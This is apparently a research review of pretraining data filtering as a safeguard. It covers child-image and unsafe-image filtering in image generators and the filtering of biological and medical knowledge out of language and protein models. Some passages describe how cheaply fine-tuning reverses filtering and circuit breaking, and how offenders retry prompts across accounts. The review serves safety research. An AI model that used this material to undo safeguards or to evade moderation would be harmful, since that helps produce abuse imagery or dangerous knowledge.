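Koltermann reports that unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, while filtered models drew older women alone. Mothers photographed with small children tend to be young, so removing those photographs leaves an older group. The age difference disappeared on LAION-Face when the filter made fewer false positives, but it remained on CC3M. The LAION-Face result suggests that the main filter had also removed young women by mistake.

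Creţu and colleagues trained only one model with each filter on each dataset, so chance variation between training runs could explain some of these differences. They expect larger datasets to retain enough images of playgrounds, but not to prevent shifts such as the one in mothers' ages, because the filter would still remove images of some kinds of mothers more often than others.

Standard quality scores barely reflected this. The team used CMMD, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, on four sets of captions. Only two of the eight comparisons showed a significant change, both for CC3M, where scores worsened by 3% and 5%.

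Other tests have found that filtering does more harm to a model's other abilities. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared a generator trained on CC12M, a larger collection of web images, with one trained without the 38% of pairs that a vision-language model had tagged with any of 11 categories. The categories included children, weapons and famous characters, but also dogs and jeans. Filtering cut the success rate of requests for these concepts, averaged over the categories, from 56.4% to 5.9%. The score for following unrelated prompts fell from 84.2 to 79.3.

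Their filter removed more data than the one for CC3M, and their test checks details such as the number of objects, which CMMD can miss. Sundara Rajan and colleagues also tried keeping the restricted images but confining what the model learned from them to a part developers can detach. This recovered some of the lost quality, scoring 82.3, but 13.3% of restricted requests succeeded.

### Filtering as one of several safeguards

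Creţu and colleagues tested small models that produced 256-by-256-pixel images, and their stand-in covers only clothed children with visible faces. They also tested filtering alone, but a company that runs a generator on its own servers can add other safeguards. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) groups the defences for image generators into dataset curation, detection of harmful prompts, fine-tuning and moderation of finished images. Thorn likewise lists separating children from adult sexual content alongside safety testing and technical safeguards.

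Invented figures show how filtering could help in such a system. Suppose an unfiltered model succeeds in 78% of attempts and a filtered one in 23%, and checks on prompts and images block 95% of the successes. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a user would need about 75 attempts with the unfiltered model and about 260 with the filtered one. The filter therefore adds about 185 attempts when combined with the checks, compared with about ten without them. Each blocked attempt also gives the company another chance to notice the user and close the account.

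The real gain could be smaller. Filtering makes the depicted children older, and a 15-year-old may be harder for an image check to recognise as a child than a 7-year-old. Creţu and colleagues point out that offenders can also spread their attempts over several accounts, and they call for research on how filtering works together with other defences. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that, for unsafe images in general, data curation and the choice of text encoder both help, but neither makes a model safe on its own.

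Filtering may also protect people who are not trying to misuse a model. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, and a model that rarely draws children is less likely to include a child in such a picture. The attempts measure misses this benefit because it applies only to users who want the prohibited image.

Outsiders can rarely check how well a company's safeguards work together. Kale and colleagues looked for public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators and found it for nine. Only the documents for OpenAI's two Sora models reported evaluations related to children and child sexual abuse material. The other companies may have had safeguards they did not describe.

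For models that anyone can download, most other safeguards are unavailable or easy to remove. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, and they list resistance to harmful fine-tuning among the most urgent open problems.

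## How much leftover unsafe data matters

Creţu and colleagues showed what a generator could draw after one imperfect filter, but not how the results would change if the filter missed half as many images, or none. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues studied this question for unsafe images in general. They trained the same generator repeatedly on datasets that differed only in size and share of unsafe images.

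### One generator, seven datasets

The team started with 7.94 million pictures that other AI models had generated. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that classifies images as safe or unsafe, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) under nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons, self-harm and disasters. The team built seven datasets from this collection. One left out every flagged image, and two contained extra copies of the flagged images to raise their share.

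Each finished model then generated images for 10,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were ordinary and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they were meant to draw out unsafe content, with 1,000 for each category. The table shows the share of generated images that LlavaGuard judged unsafe, in per cent:

| Training images | Flagged images | Share flagged | All prompts | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
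|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6 | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2 | 21.5 | 0.6 | 23.8 |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 29.0 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 23.5 | 1.4 | 26.0 |

The number of unsafe images in the training data affected the rate only when the prompt asked for something unsafe. With ordinary prompts, the rate stayed near 1%, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to classifier errors. The figures for all prompts are therefore useful for comparing the models but are far higher than the rate in everyday use. With only 1,000 ordinary prompts per model, a real rise from 1% to 1.5% would have been easy to miss, and such a rise would matter to a service that makes billions of images.

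Three other safety classifiers were also run on the images. The share of images rated unsafe varied by classifier, from 9.2% to 19.3% for the model trained without flagged images. But on all three, the share was lowest for that model, higher for the model trained on the original data, and highest for the model trained on 5% flagged images.

To see how much the results vary by chance, the team trained each of the first two models in the table with five random seeds, then generated images from every trained model with five image seeds. The rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% with no flagged images in the training data, and from 20.6% to 22.9% with 1.2% flagged images. These figures may contain a copying mistake, because for both datasets the five results from one model with different image seeds are identical to the five results from different models with one image seed. However, a separate repetition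 with two training seeds gave 15.6% both times without flagged images, and 20.0% and 19.7% with them, which supports the main finding.

The effect levels off quickly. Going from 5% to 9.6% flagged images added less than one percentage point. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a curve, where p is the flagged share in per cent:

unsafe output = 16.6 + 10.6 × p¹·¹⁶ / (1.2¹·¹⁶ + p¹·¹⁶)

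The second term is zero when p is zero and approaches 10.6 as p grows, reaching half of that at p = 1.2. If a filter with 94% recall cut the flagged share from 1.2% to about 0.07%, unsafe output on this curve would be only about 0.4 points above its level at zero, so improving the filter further would gain little. This is a guess, because the lowest share above zero that the team tested was 0.6%, in an extra run. The fit is also weakly constrained, since the curve has four adjustable numbers and the seven datasets have only four different shares.

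The effect of including flagged images varied widely by category. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged images but added only 0.8 points to the unsafe output, even in the dataset with 9.6% flagged images. A model can probably learn what a weapon looks like from harmless pictures. Nude output rose more, although nude images made up only about 0.34% of the original dataset. Including them and the other flagged images raised nude output from 2.7% to 4.5% of all generated images. For comparison, children still appeared in about 0.6% of CC3M after Creţu's filter.

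### Proportion and count

Two comparisons among the seven datasets separate the share of unsafe images from their number. The original dataset and one of the million-image datasets both have a share of 1.2%, but the original contains eight times as many flagged images. The models trained on them had similar rates, 20.6% and 21.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The other million-image dataset contains the same 96,000 flagged images as the original, but they make up 9.6% of it, and the model trained on it had a rate of 26.2%.

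So the proportion of unsafe images, not their number, predicted the result. The model trained on 100,000 images is a partial exception because it did worse than the others with the same proportion. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that such a small dataset lacks variety.

Every model trained for the same number of steps and processed 25.6 million examples, repeating images as necessary. Whatever the size of the dataset, about 310,000 of those examples were flagged images when the share was 1.2%, and about 2.5 million were when it was 9.6%. The models with a higher share therefore also trained on unsafe images more times in total, and that total, rather than the proportion, could be the real cause.

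To test this, the team trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6% flagged images. Its rate was 18.4% halfway through and 18.8% at the end, although it had trained on twice as many unsafe examples by then. This is weak evidence that the proportion of unsafe examples matters more than their number. The standard model with a 1.2% share trained on about as many unsafe examples and had a rate of 20.0% on the same prompts, but the gap between 18.8% and 20.0% is small enough to be sampling error, and the team ran the longer training only once.

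A developer with a fixed computing budget may not need to know which explanation is right. Removing a given fraction of the unsafe images worked about as well with 8 million images as with 1 million, even though eight times as many unsafe images remained. It is unclear whether this holds for commercial datasets, which can be hundreds of times larger.

### What "zero" means

The first dataset in the table contains no unsafe images according to LlavaGuard. Another detector might flag some, so the 16.6% could come from images that LlavaGuard missed.

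Friedrich and colleagues ran the three other classifiers on the training data and kept only the images that all four judged safe, the same union rule that MONET's developers used with their three detectors. This discarded 14.7% of the supposedly clean images, mostly because of one strict classifier, LlamaGuard-3. A new model trained on the rest still had an unsafe rate of 13.6%.

Even that three-point drop is uncertain, because 13.6% is within the range of rates from repeated runs with the ordinary filter. When the team compared the two filters on datasets of 769,000 images each, the rates were 13.8% and 15.3%.

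At least two of the three other classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed. The team also argues that these likely misses are "far too little to explain a 13–23% output rate". This argument is weak on its own, because their main experiment shows that the share of unsafe output can be much larger than the share of unsafe training data. Adding 1.2% flagged images raised the share of unsafe output by about four percentage points. If the 1.0% had a similar effect, removing those images could account for the whole drop from 16.6% to 13.6%.

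The retrained model is better evidence. Missed images could explain the remaining 13.6% only if all four classifiers missed them. That is possible, since detectors tend to miss the same cases, such as pictures where only a small area is explicit. Comparing the classifiers with each other cannot reveal misses they share. People could check a random sample instead, but even if they found nothing unsafe in 3,000 images, the rate could still be 0.1%, or about 6,700 images in the strictly filtered dataset.

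Shared misses still seem unlikely to explain everything. LlavaGuard also judged the generated images, so the model would have to learn to make images that LlavaGuard recognises as unsafe from training images that LlavaGuard missed. This might happen if a small detail in a training photograph became the main subject of a generated image, but it would have to happen often. On the fitted curve, unsafe training images add at most 10.6 points, less than 13.6. But this comparison is inconclusive, because the curve assumes that the first dataset is truly clean.

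Training on real photographs did not eliminate unsafe output either. The team trained a model on 1.49 million web images from MONET that had passed both MONET's own filters and LlavaGuard, and its unsafe output rate was 23.1%. They conclude that the floor (the unsafe output that remains at zero flagged images) is not limited to AI-generated training data. But the four classifiers together flagged 6.1% of the MONET images, and the team did not train a model without the flagged images, which may account for some of the 23.1%.

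### Unsafe images from safe parts

Friedrich and colleagues favour composition as the explanation. A model that has learned from harmless pictures what people, knives and red liquid look like may be able to combine them into a violent scene. Some of their categories require little more than this. A house fire, for example, counts as a disaster, and a model could draw one after training on houses and campfires.

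*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* supports this idea, finding that generators which follow prompts more faithfully are more likely to combine harmless concepts into harmful scenes. However, tripling the size of Friedrich's model left the floor almost unchanged, at 16.3%, although one might expect a larger model to combine concepts better.

Few prompts produce unsafe images every time, so a fixed set of prompts does not explain the floor. When the team ran each of 256 prompts 16 times on the model trained on no flagged images, 57% never produced an unsafe image, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did. A determined user could therefore often succeed by trying again, as with the child-filtered models.

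Friedrich and colleagues concluded that composition was the cause mostly by ruling out other causes. A direct test would also remove some of the harmless parts from the training data, such as all knives or all red liquid, and measure whether violent output fell.

The team has not ruled out false alarms by the classifier as one cause. A quarter of the way through training, when the models still drew badly, LlavaGuard judged about 29% to 34% of their images unsafe. The rate was almost the same for models trained on data with 0% and 1.2% flagged images, and it fell as training continued. In a later experiment, the team noticed that severely distorted images could trigger LlavaGuard, so some of the final 16.6% may be poorly drawn bodies. Distortion alone cannot explain that rate, because images from ordinary prompts should then trigger the classifier too. But a distorted figure drawn for a violent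 prompt might look injured. Human raters could measure how common these mistakes are.

### The text encoder's share

The generator's text encoder had learned before the experiment from its own very large dataset, which the team's filter did not cover. To measure the encoder's contribution, the team trained new models with two other encoders, CLIP's and SafeCLIP's. SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP that its developers trained further to remove unsafe concepts.

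| Text encoder | Unsafe output, no flagged images | Unsafe output, 1.2% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the standard one) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering the images lowered the rate of unsafe output by three to four points with every encoder, and SafeCLIP lowered it further with or without filtering. Together, filtering and SafeCLIP cut the rate from 20.6% to 9.6%. SafeCLIP and CLIP share a design, so comparing them gives the fairest estimate of what safety training adds, which is about five points on the filtered data.

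This shows that the encoder can reduce unsafe output, but not that it caused the floor. SafeCLIP may work partly like a prompt filter. If it turns a request for a bloody fight into numbers close to those for a harmless request, the generator will draw something safe even if it could have drawn the fight.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the floor to what the text encoder had learned before the experiment. They later dropped that conclusion, partly because of a new test. They averaged the encoder's outputs for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and took the difference as an "unsafe direction". Removing this direction from the encoder's output did not lower the unsafe rate, which was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error.

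Removing a single direction may not be enough, however. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured how many independent directions the encodings of unsafe terms occupied, using 30 terms in each of seven categories. The terms in a typical category occupied about 22 directions, and those in all seven together occupied 187. They found similar patterns in other encoders, including one from the T5 family. Removing only one direction would leave most of the unsafe meaning in place, so the encoder may contribute more to the floor than Friedrich's test suggests.

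### Image quality and later fine-tuning

Removing the flagged images had no measurable effect on three standard scores for image quality and agreement with the prompt. This is not surprising, since the filter removed only 1.2% of the data. We can't use this result to predict the effect of a filter that removes 38%, like the one Sundara Rajan and colleagues tested.

Fine-tuning undid much of the benefit of filtering. The team fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe, and unsafe output rose in every case. For the model trained without flagged images, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, about the same rate as the model trained with 5% flagged images had before fine-tuning. That model's rate rose to 29.9%, so filtering still made some difference.

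Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models draw more realistically, which makes their unsafe images easier to recognise. Overtraining could be another reason, because the models went through the small set of pictures about 1,600 times, but the rate again rose by 8.7 points when the team repeated the experiment with a twentieth as many steps. With SafeCLIP, a safer encoder, it still rose by 9.4 points, from 9.2% to 18.6%.

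Black Forest Labs (2026), an image-generation company, reports that targeted safety fine-tuning after the main training run reduces its models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98%. Because later training can change how safe a model is, a developer who relies on filtering should test the model again after every later stage.

### How many images teach a face or a style

Other research suggests that the number of images does matter. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) defines the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images a generator needs to produce a recognisable version of a particular person or artist's style.

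Measuring this directly would mean training many models with different numbers of images of the same person. The team instead compared different people and artists within finished models. They took four groups of 400 names and estimated how many training images showed each person or style. They then generated 1,000 images per name, measured how closely these resembled the real images, and looked for the number of training images at which the resemblance jumped.

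The published version, *How Many Images Does It Take?*, gives these thresholds, in numbers of images:

| Model | Training pairs | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
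| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The thresholds stay within a few hundred images of each other, although the largest dataset is almost fifteen times the size of the smallest. For celebrities, the threshold is about one image in 640,000 in the smallest dataset and one in 9.5 million in the largest. If only the share mattered, the threshold in the largest dataset would be about 9,000 images of a celebrity, not 617. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in other ways, including their text encoders.

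Fifteen participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their ratings matched the thresholds' predictions in 82.5% of cases. The team also fine-tuned a model on concepts it had never seen, and it needed about 250 images of each. Ren and colleagues needed only about 22 paintings per artist, but their adapters were designed to learn one style at a time from a few examples.

The method assumes that every image of a person is equally useful, which Verma and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true. One celebrity appeared in 706 images but alone in only six, and the model could not imitate her well. Politicians appeared alone about twice as often as celebrities, which may be why the politicians' thresholds are lower.

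Alternate spellings of names caused a different problem. The training data seemed to contain only 172 images of the actor Thandiwe Newton, yet the model could draw her. Another 12,177 images used the spelling "Thandie". A developer who searched for only one spelling when removing her pictures could leave behind many times more than the model needs to learn her face.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different abilities. A generator can't reproduce a particular stranger's appearance from pictures of other people, so it needs enough examples of that person, and the threshold marks how many. Friedrich's experiment measured how often a model produces anything from nine broad categories, many of which it can partly construct from safe images. The smallest dataset with flagged images had 1,200 of them, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model is trained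 on only a handful.

The amount of training may also explain part of the difference. Friedrich's models all trained for the same number of steps, so a larger dataset meant fewer repetitions of each image. If developers train longer on larger datasets, 500 pictures of one person repeat about as often in a large dataset as in a small one, and the number of pictures becomes a better guide than their share of the dataset.

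To prevent imitation of one person, a developer should therefore leave few images of that person, perhaps fewer than 200, however large the dataset. For children, the share of the dataset may be the better guide, because they are a broad category, more like nudity than like one celebrity's face. Creţu's filter left about 519,000 images of children in LAION-Face, or 2.1% of the filtered data, which is high by either measure.

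## Keyword list followed by classifier: the text-only case

The best-documented cascade filters text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used one to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models that anyone can download. They trained otherwise identical models with and without the filter, then measured how much of the difference remained after further training.

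The team filtered out harmless specialist knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge so that they could publish their methods. They defined this proxy using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology, and 24,453 related research papers.

### Building the filter

The researchers gave 15,231 of those papers to Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, and had it pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. Llama then reviewed the terms one at a time and discarded any that did not point to biological risk on their own. Finally, the researchers compared these papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the risk-related papers.

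This left 6,178 terms. Some of them, such as "coronaviruses", "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics", also appear in plenty of harmless text, so the filter acts only on documents that contain at least two listed terms.

The team tried two ways of handling those documents. The simpler one deletes them all, and the other uses a classifier to choose which to delete. The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were research papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in other forms, so the team had a smaller version of Llama rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They also had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged. They set the classifier's threshold at about 0.01, so it deletes even documents that it rates 98% likely to be harmless.

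Training had two stages. The main stage used 410 million web documents, 8.42% of which contained two or more listed terms. The final stage used 89 million documents, with a larger share of scientific papers and exercises, and 9.36% contained two or more. In the final stage, the classifier reduced the share of documents removed to 4.96%, which kept about 3.9 million more documents in the training data.

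### Recall on papers and precision on web pages

On held-out research papers and their rewritten versions, the keyword list had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. When the team added web documents to the test, recall was 98.2% and precision was 44.0%. They did not publish the classifier's recall or precision.

The list's recall on the web is unknown, because all the web pages in the larger test came from documents that the list had already flagged. The 98% is good evidence about research papers, though the papers tested came from the same collection as the list.

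Precision on the web was probably much lower than either test suggests. Llama classified only about 11% of the flagged web documents as relevant, even though it was instructed to count borderline cases. If those documents were typical, the simpler design deleted about 35 million documents from the main training data, and roughly 30 million of them were harmless.

Creţu's longest list of words for children had a recall of only 46% on captions when it matched whole words. A caption may have only ten words where a listed term could appear, while a research paper has thousands. Virologists also have to name the virus they study, but parents can caption a photograph without mentioning the child in it.

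The classifier did not clear every harmless document that the keyword list had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues found that the removed documents included a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting C# code.

### What a second stage can't recover

The classifier receives only documents that the keyword list has flagged. It can keep the oil report in the training data, but it can't catch a document that explains an experiment in plain words or in a language the list doesn't cover.

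A union of caption and image detectors avoids this limit because the image detector can catch a child whom the caption doesn't mention. If Creţu and colleagues had used their longest keyword list as the first stage of a cascade, they would have lost more than half the images of children before any model was run on them.

A text document has no such separate evidence, since both stages read the same words, but a classifier that considers the whole text might recognise a relevant document that contains none of the listed terms. Running the classifier on the documents that the keyword list flagged in the main training data took about 0.2% as much computation as training the model. At the same rate, running it on every document would have taken about 2.6%. Removing every document flagged by either the list or the classifier was therefore computationally feasible, though it would also have removed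 more harmless text.

The cascade, including running Llama, added 0.83% to the training computation. For an image generator, checking every picture with LLaVA could take as much computation as training the generator.

### Results on knowledge tests

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Before testing them, they dropped 405 of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions because three other models all picked the right answer without being shown the question. They also made a harder version in which the model scores each possible answer separately and can't compare them. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 25 on both biology tests. MMLU is a broad test of school and university subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading.

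| Filter in main stage / final stage | Biology, options together | Biology, options separate | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords / keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords / cascade | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Cascade / cascade | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the options were scored separately, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were presented together. Some of the remaining lead may come from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, and some may come from knowledge learned from documents that the filter missed.

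Sampling error on the biology tests is about three percentage points either way, too large to rank the three filters. There is no sign that the documents the classifier saved brought back much of the knowledge. The classifier may have helped on MMLU, where the keyword-only model lost 1.7 points and the model with a cascade in the final stage lost almost nothing. But the team trained only one model per design, so small differences may be chance. One of the models even gained seven points at guessing the last word of a passage, which has little to do with biology.

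The unfiltered model was also weak for its size. Llama 3.1, which is only slightly larger, scored 64.6% on the same biology questions with the answer options shown together. A more capable model might learn more from whatever the filter leaves in the data.

### Resistance to further training

To see how long the effect would last, the team trained the finished models on the biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), testing them along the way. For comparison, they did the same to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of an unwanted topic.

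Circuit breaking soon stopped working. The filtered models improved but still ended below the original unfiltered model's score. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the earlier methods.

*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's shorter account of the work, uses the term "resistance" rather than "robustness" because O'Brien and colleagues don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation needed to reverse the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle,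 since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information a user supplies. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of one paragraph wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while preserving biology by removing only the relevant tokens, much as CommonPool's developers blurred faces and kept the rest of the picture. The paper's models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

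In the milder version, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The stricter version also replaces each medical token with a blank marker. A small classifier selects the tokens using the words on both sides, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

For the largest model, the stricter version of token filtering worked far better than deleting documents. The token-filtered model used 7,000 times as much computation as a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, the multiple was about 30. Both multiples grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in more distant subjects.

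Rathi and Radford also tested how much labelling errors matter. They flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and found that errors did less and less damage as they accumulated. Friedrich's experiment with unsafe images suggested the opposite, that improving an already good filter gains little. But the two measures are hard to compare. A filter's effect could fall tenfold, from a factor of 7,000 to 700, and still leave a model with very little medical knowledge.

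A poor classifier can still be useful if the developer lowers its threshold so that it removes many more tokens. This removes nearly all the medical text, and a large enough model can learn other subjects from what remains. The extra filtering made all the models somewhat worse at everything, and Rathi and Radford tested it only on models with up to 521 million parameters.

In the same study, a strong token classifier trained on labels from a weak one did better than the weak one, apparently because it learned the general pattern and not the individual mistakes. A strong document classifier trained the same way did worse than the weak one that labeled its data. Labels for whole documents or sentences were almost good enough for training a token classifier, which would make one cheaper to build for a new subject.

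These results may be too optimistic for classifiers whose errors follow a pattern. Random flips spread errors across all of medicine, but a real classifier may miss almost all of one specialty, just as classifiers that detect children tend to miss teenagers.

The effect of token filtering also lasted longer than that of document filtering or RMU, a method for making a finished model forget a subject. To catch up with the unfiltered model, a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as much medical text after strict token filtering as after RMU, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering as after RMU.

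### Protein models

A language model can also learn from protein sequences by filling in their missing parts. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data without viral proteins. Their filter used database records of each protein's source organism, so it did not need to infer the source from keywords. Its broadest version also removed close relatives of viral proteins.

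After filtering, the average correlation between the largest model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results fell by 0.12 for viral proteins. Most of that drop came from one family, the retroviruses. The model's performance on other proteins hardly changed.

Further training on the removed data restored almost all the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but even the largest model needed only about $80 of computation, roughly 0.4% of the amount used in its original training. The filter relied on database records, so filtering errors can't explain much of this result. Even a nearly complete filter can therefore be cheap to undo.

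### Training against the removed documents

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used filtered-out documents during training. They removed the most medical fifth of a web dataset and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that reversed the usual update, which made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents.

They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens:

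| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, relearning took more than 20 times as much training with suppression as with filtering alone. The side effects were small. The model became slightly worse at predicting general text, and its performance on biology declined somewhat more.

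The protection is modest in absolute terms, and every model caught up during the test. If medical papers are about as long as the biology papers in O'Brien's study, 2.09 million tokens is only about 330 papers, and 0.10 million is about 16.

Suppression also makes the classifier's errors more harmful. A medical document that the classifier misses stays in the training data and is absent from the documents used for suppression. A harmless document that it flags by mistake is removed from the training data, and the model may also be trained against it. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of the classifier, so the size of this effect is unknown.

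### Why text filters seem to last longer than image filters

Fine-tuning on about 200 pictures taught Stable Diffusion a character it had never seen, while O'Brien's filtered models had not fully caught up after 300 million tokens of biology. One reason may be the kind of knowledge involved. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise facts found in few documents and poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. In their tests, a model that another team had trained without toxic text resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered one.

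Drawing a child is somewhat like those tendencies, because an image generator can assemble much of the picture from what it learned in training about adults, toys and faces. By contrast, a language model can't infer the result of a particular virus experiment from general English.

Precise knowledge can still be easy to relearn. A cartoon character's markings and a painter's style are both precise, yet the Blank Canvas model learned a painter's style from about 22 paintings. Each is a single thing to learn, and every new picture helps with all later ones. The biology test, by contrast, covers hundreds of separate facts, and a paper about one virus may not help with a question about another. The protein models may be closer to the image generators in this respect, since patterns learned from some viral proteins probably help with the rest.

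The choice of measure also makes a large difference. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 0.1 million tokens, about a three-thousandth of what O'Brien's models received. The studies differed in subject and model size, but also in how they measured catching up. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, but it needs to know the facts to do well on an exam.

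Creţu and colleagues instead counted the attempts needed to generate a picture of a child. Their filtered CC3M model needed 12, which seems like weak protection. A language model guessing among four options would need 11 by the same measure, yet researchers take its 25% accuracy to mean it doesn't know the answer. It makes sense to treat the two differently, because a user can see at once which picture shows a child but can't tell which guess is correct.
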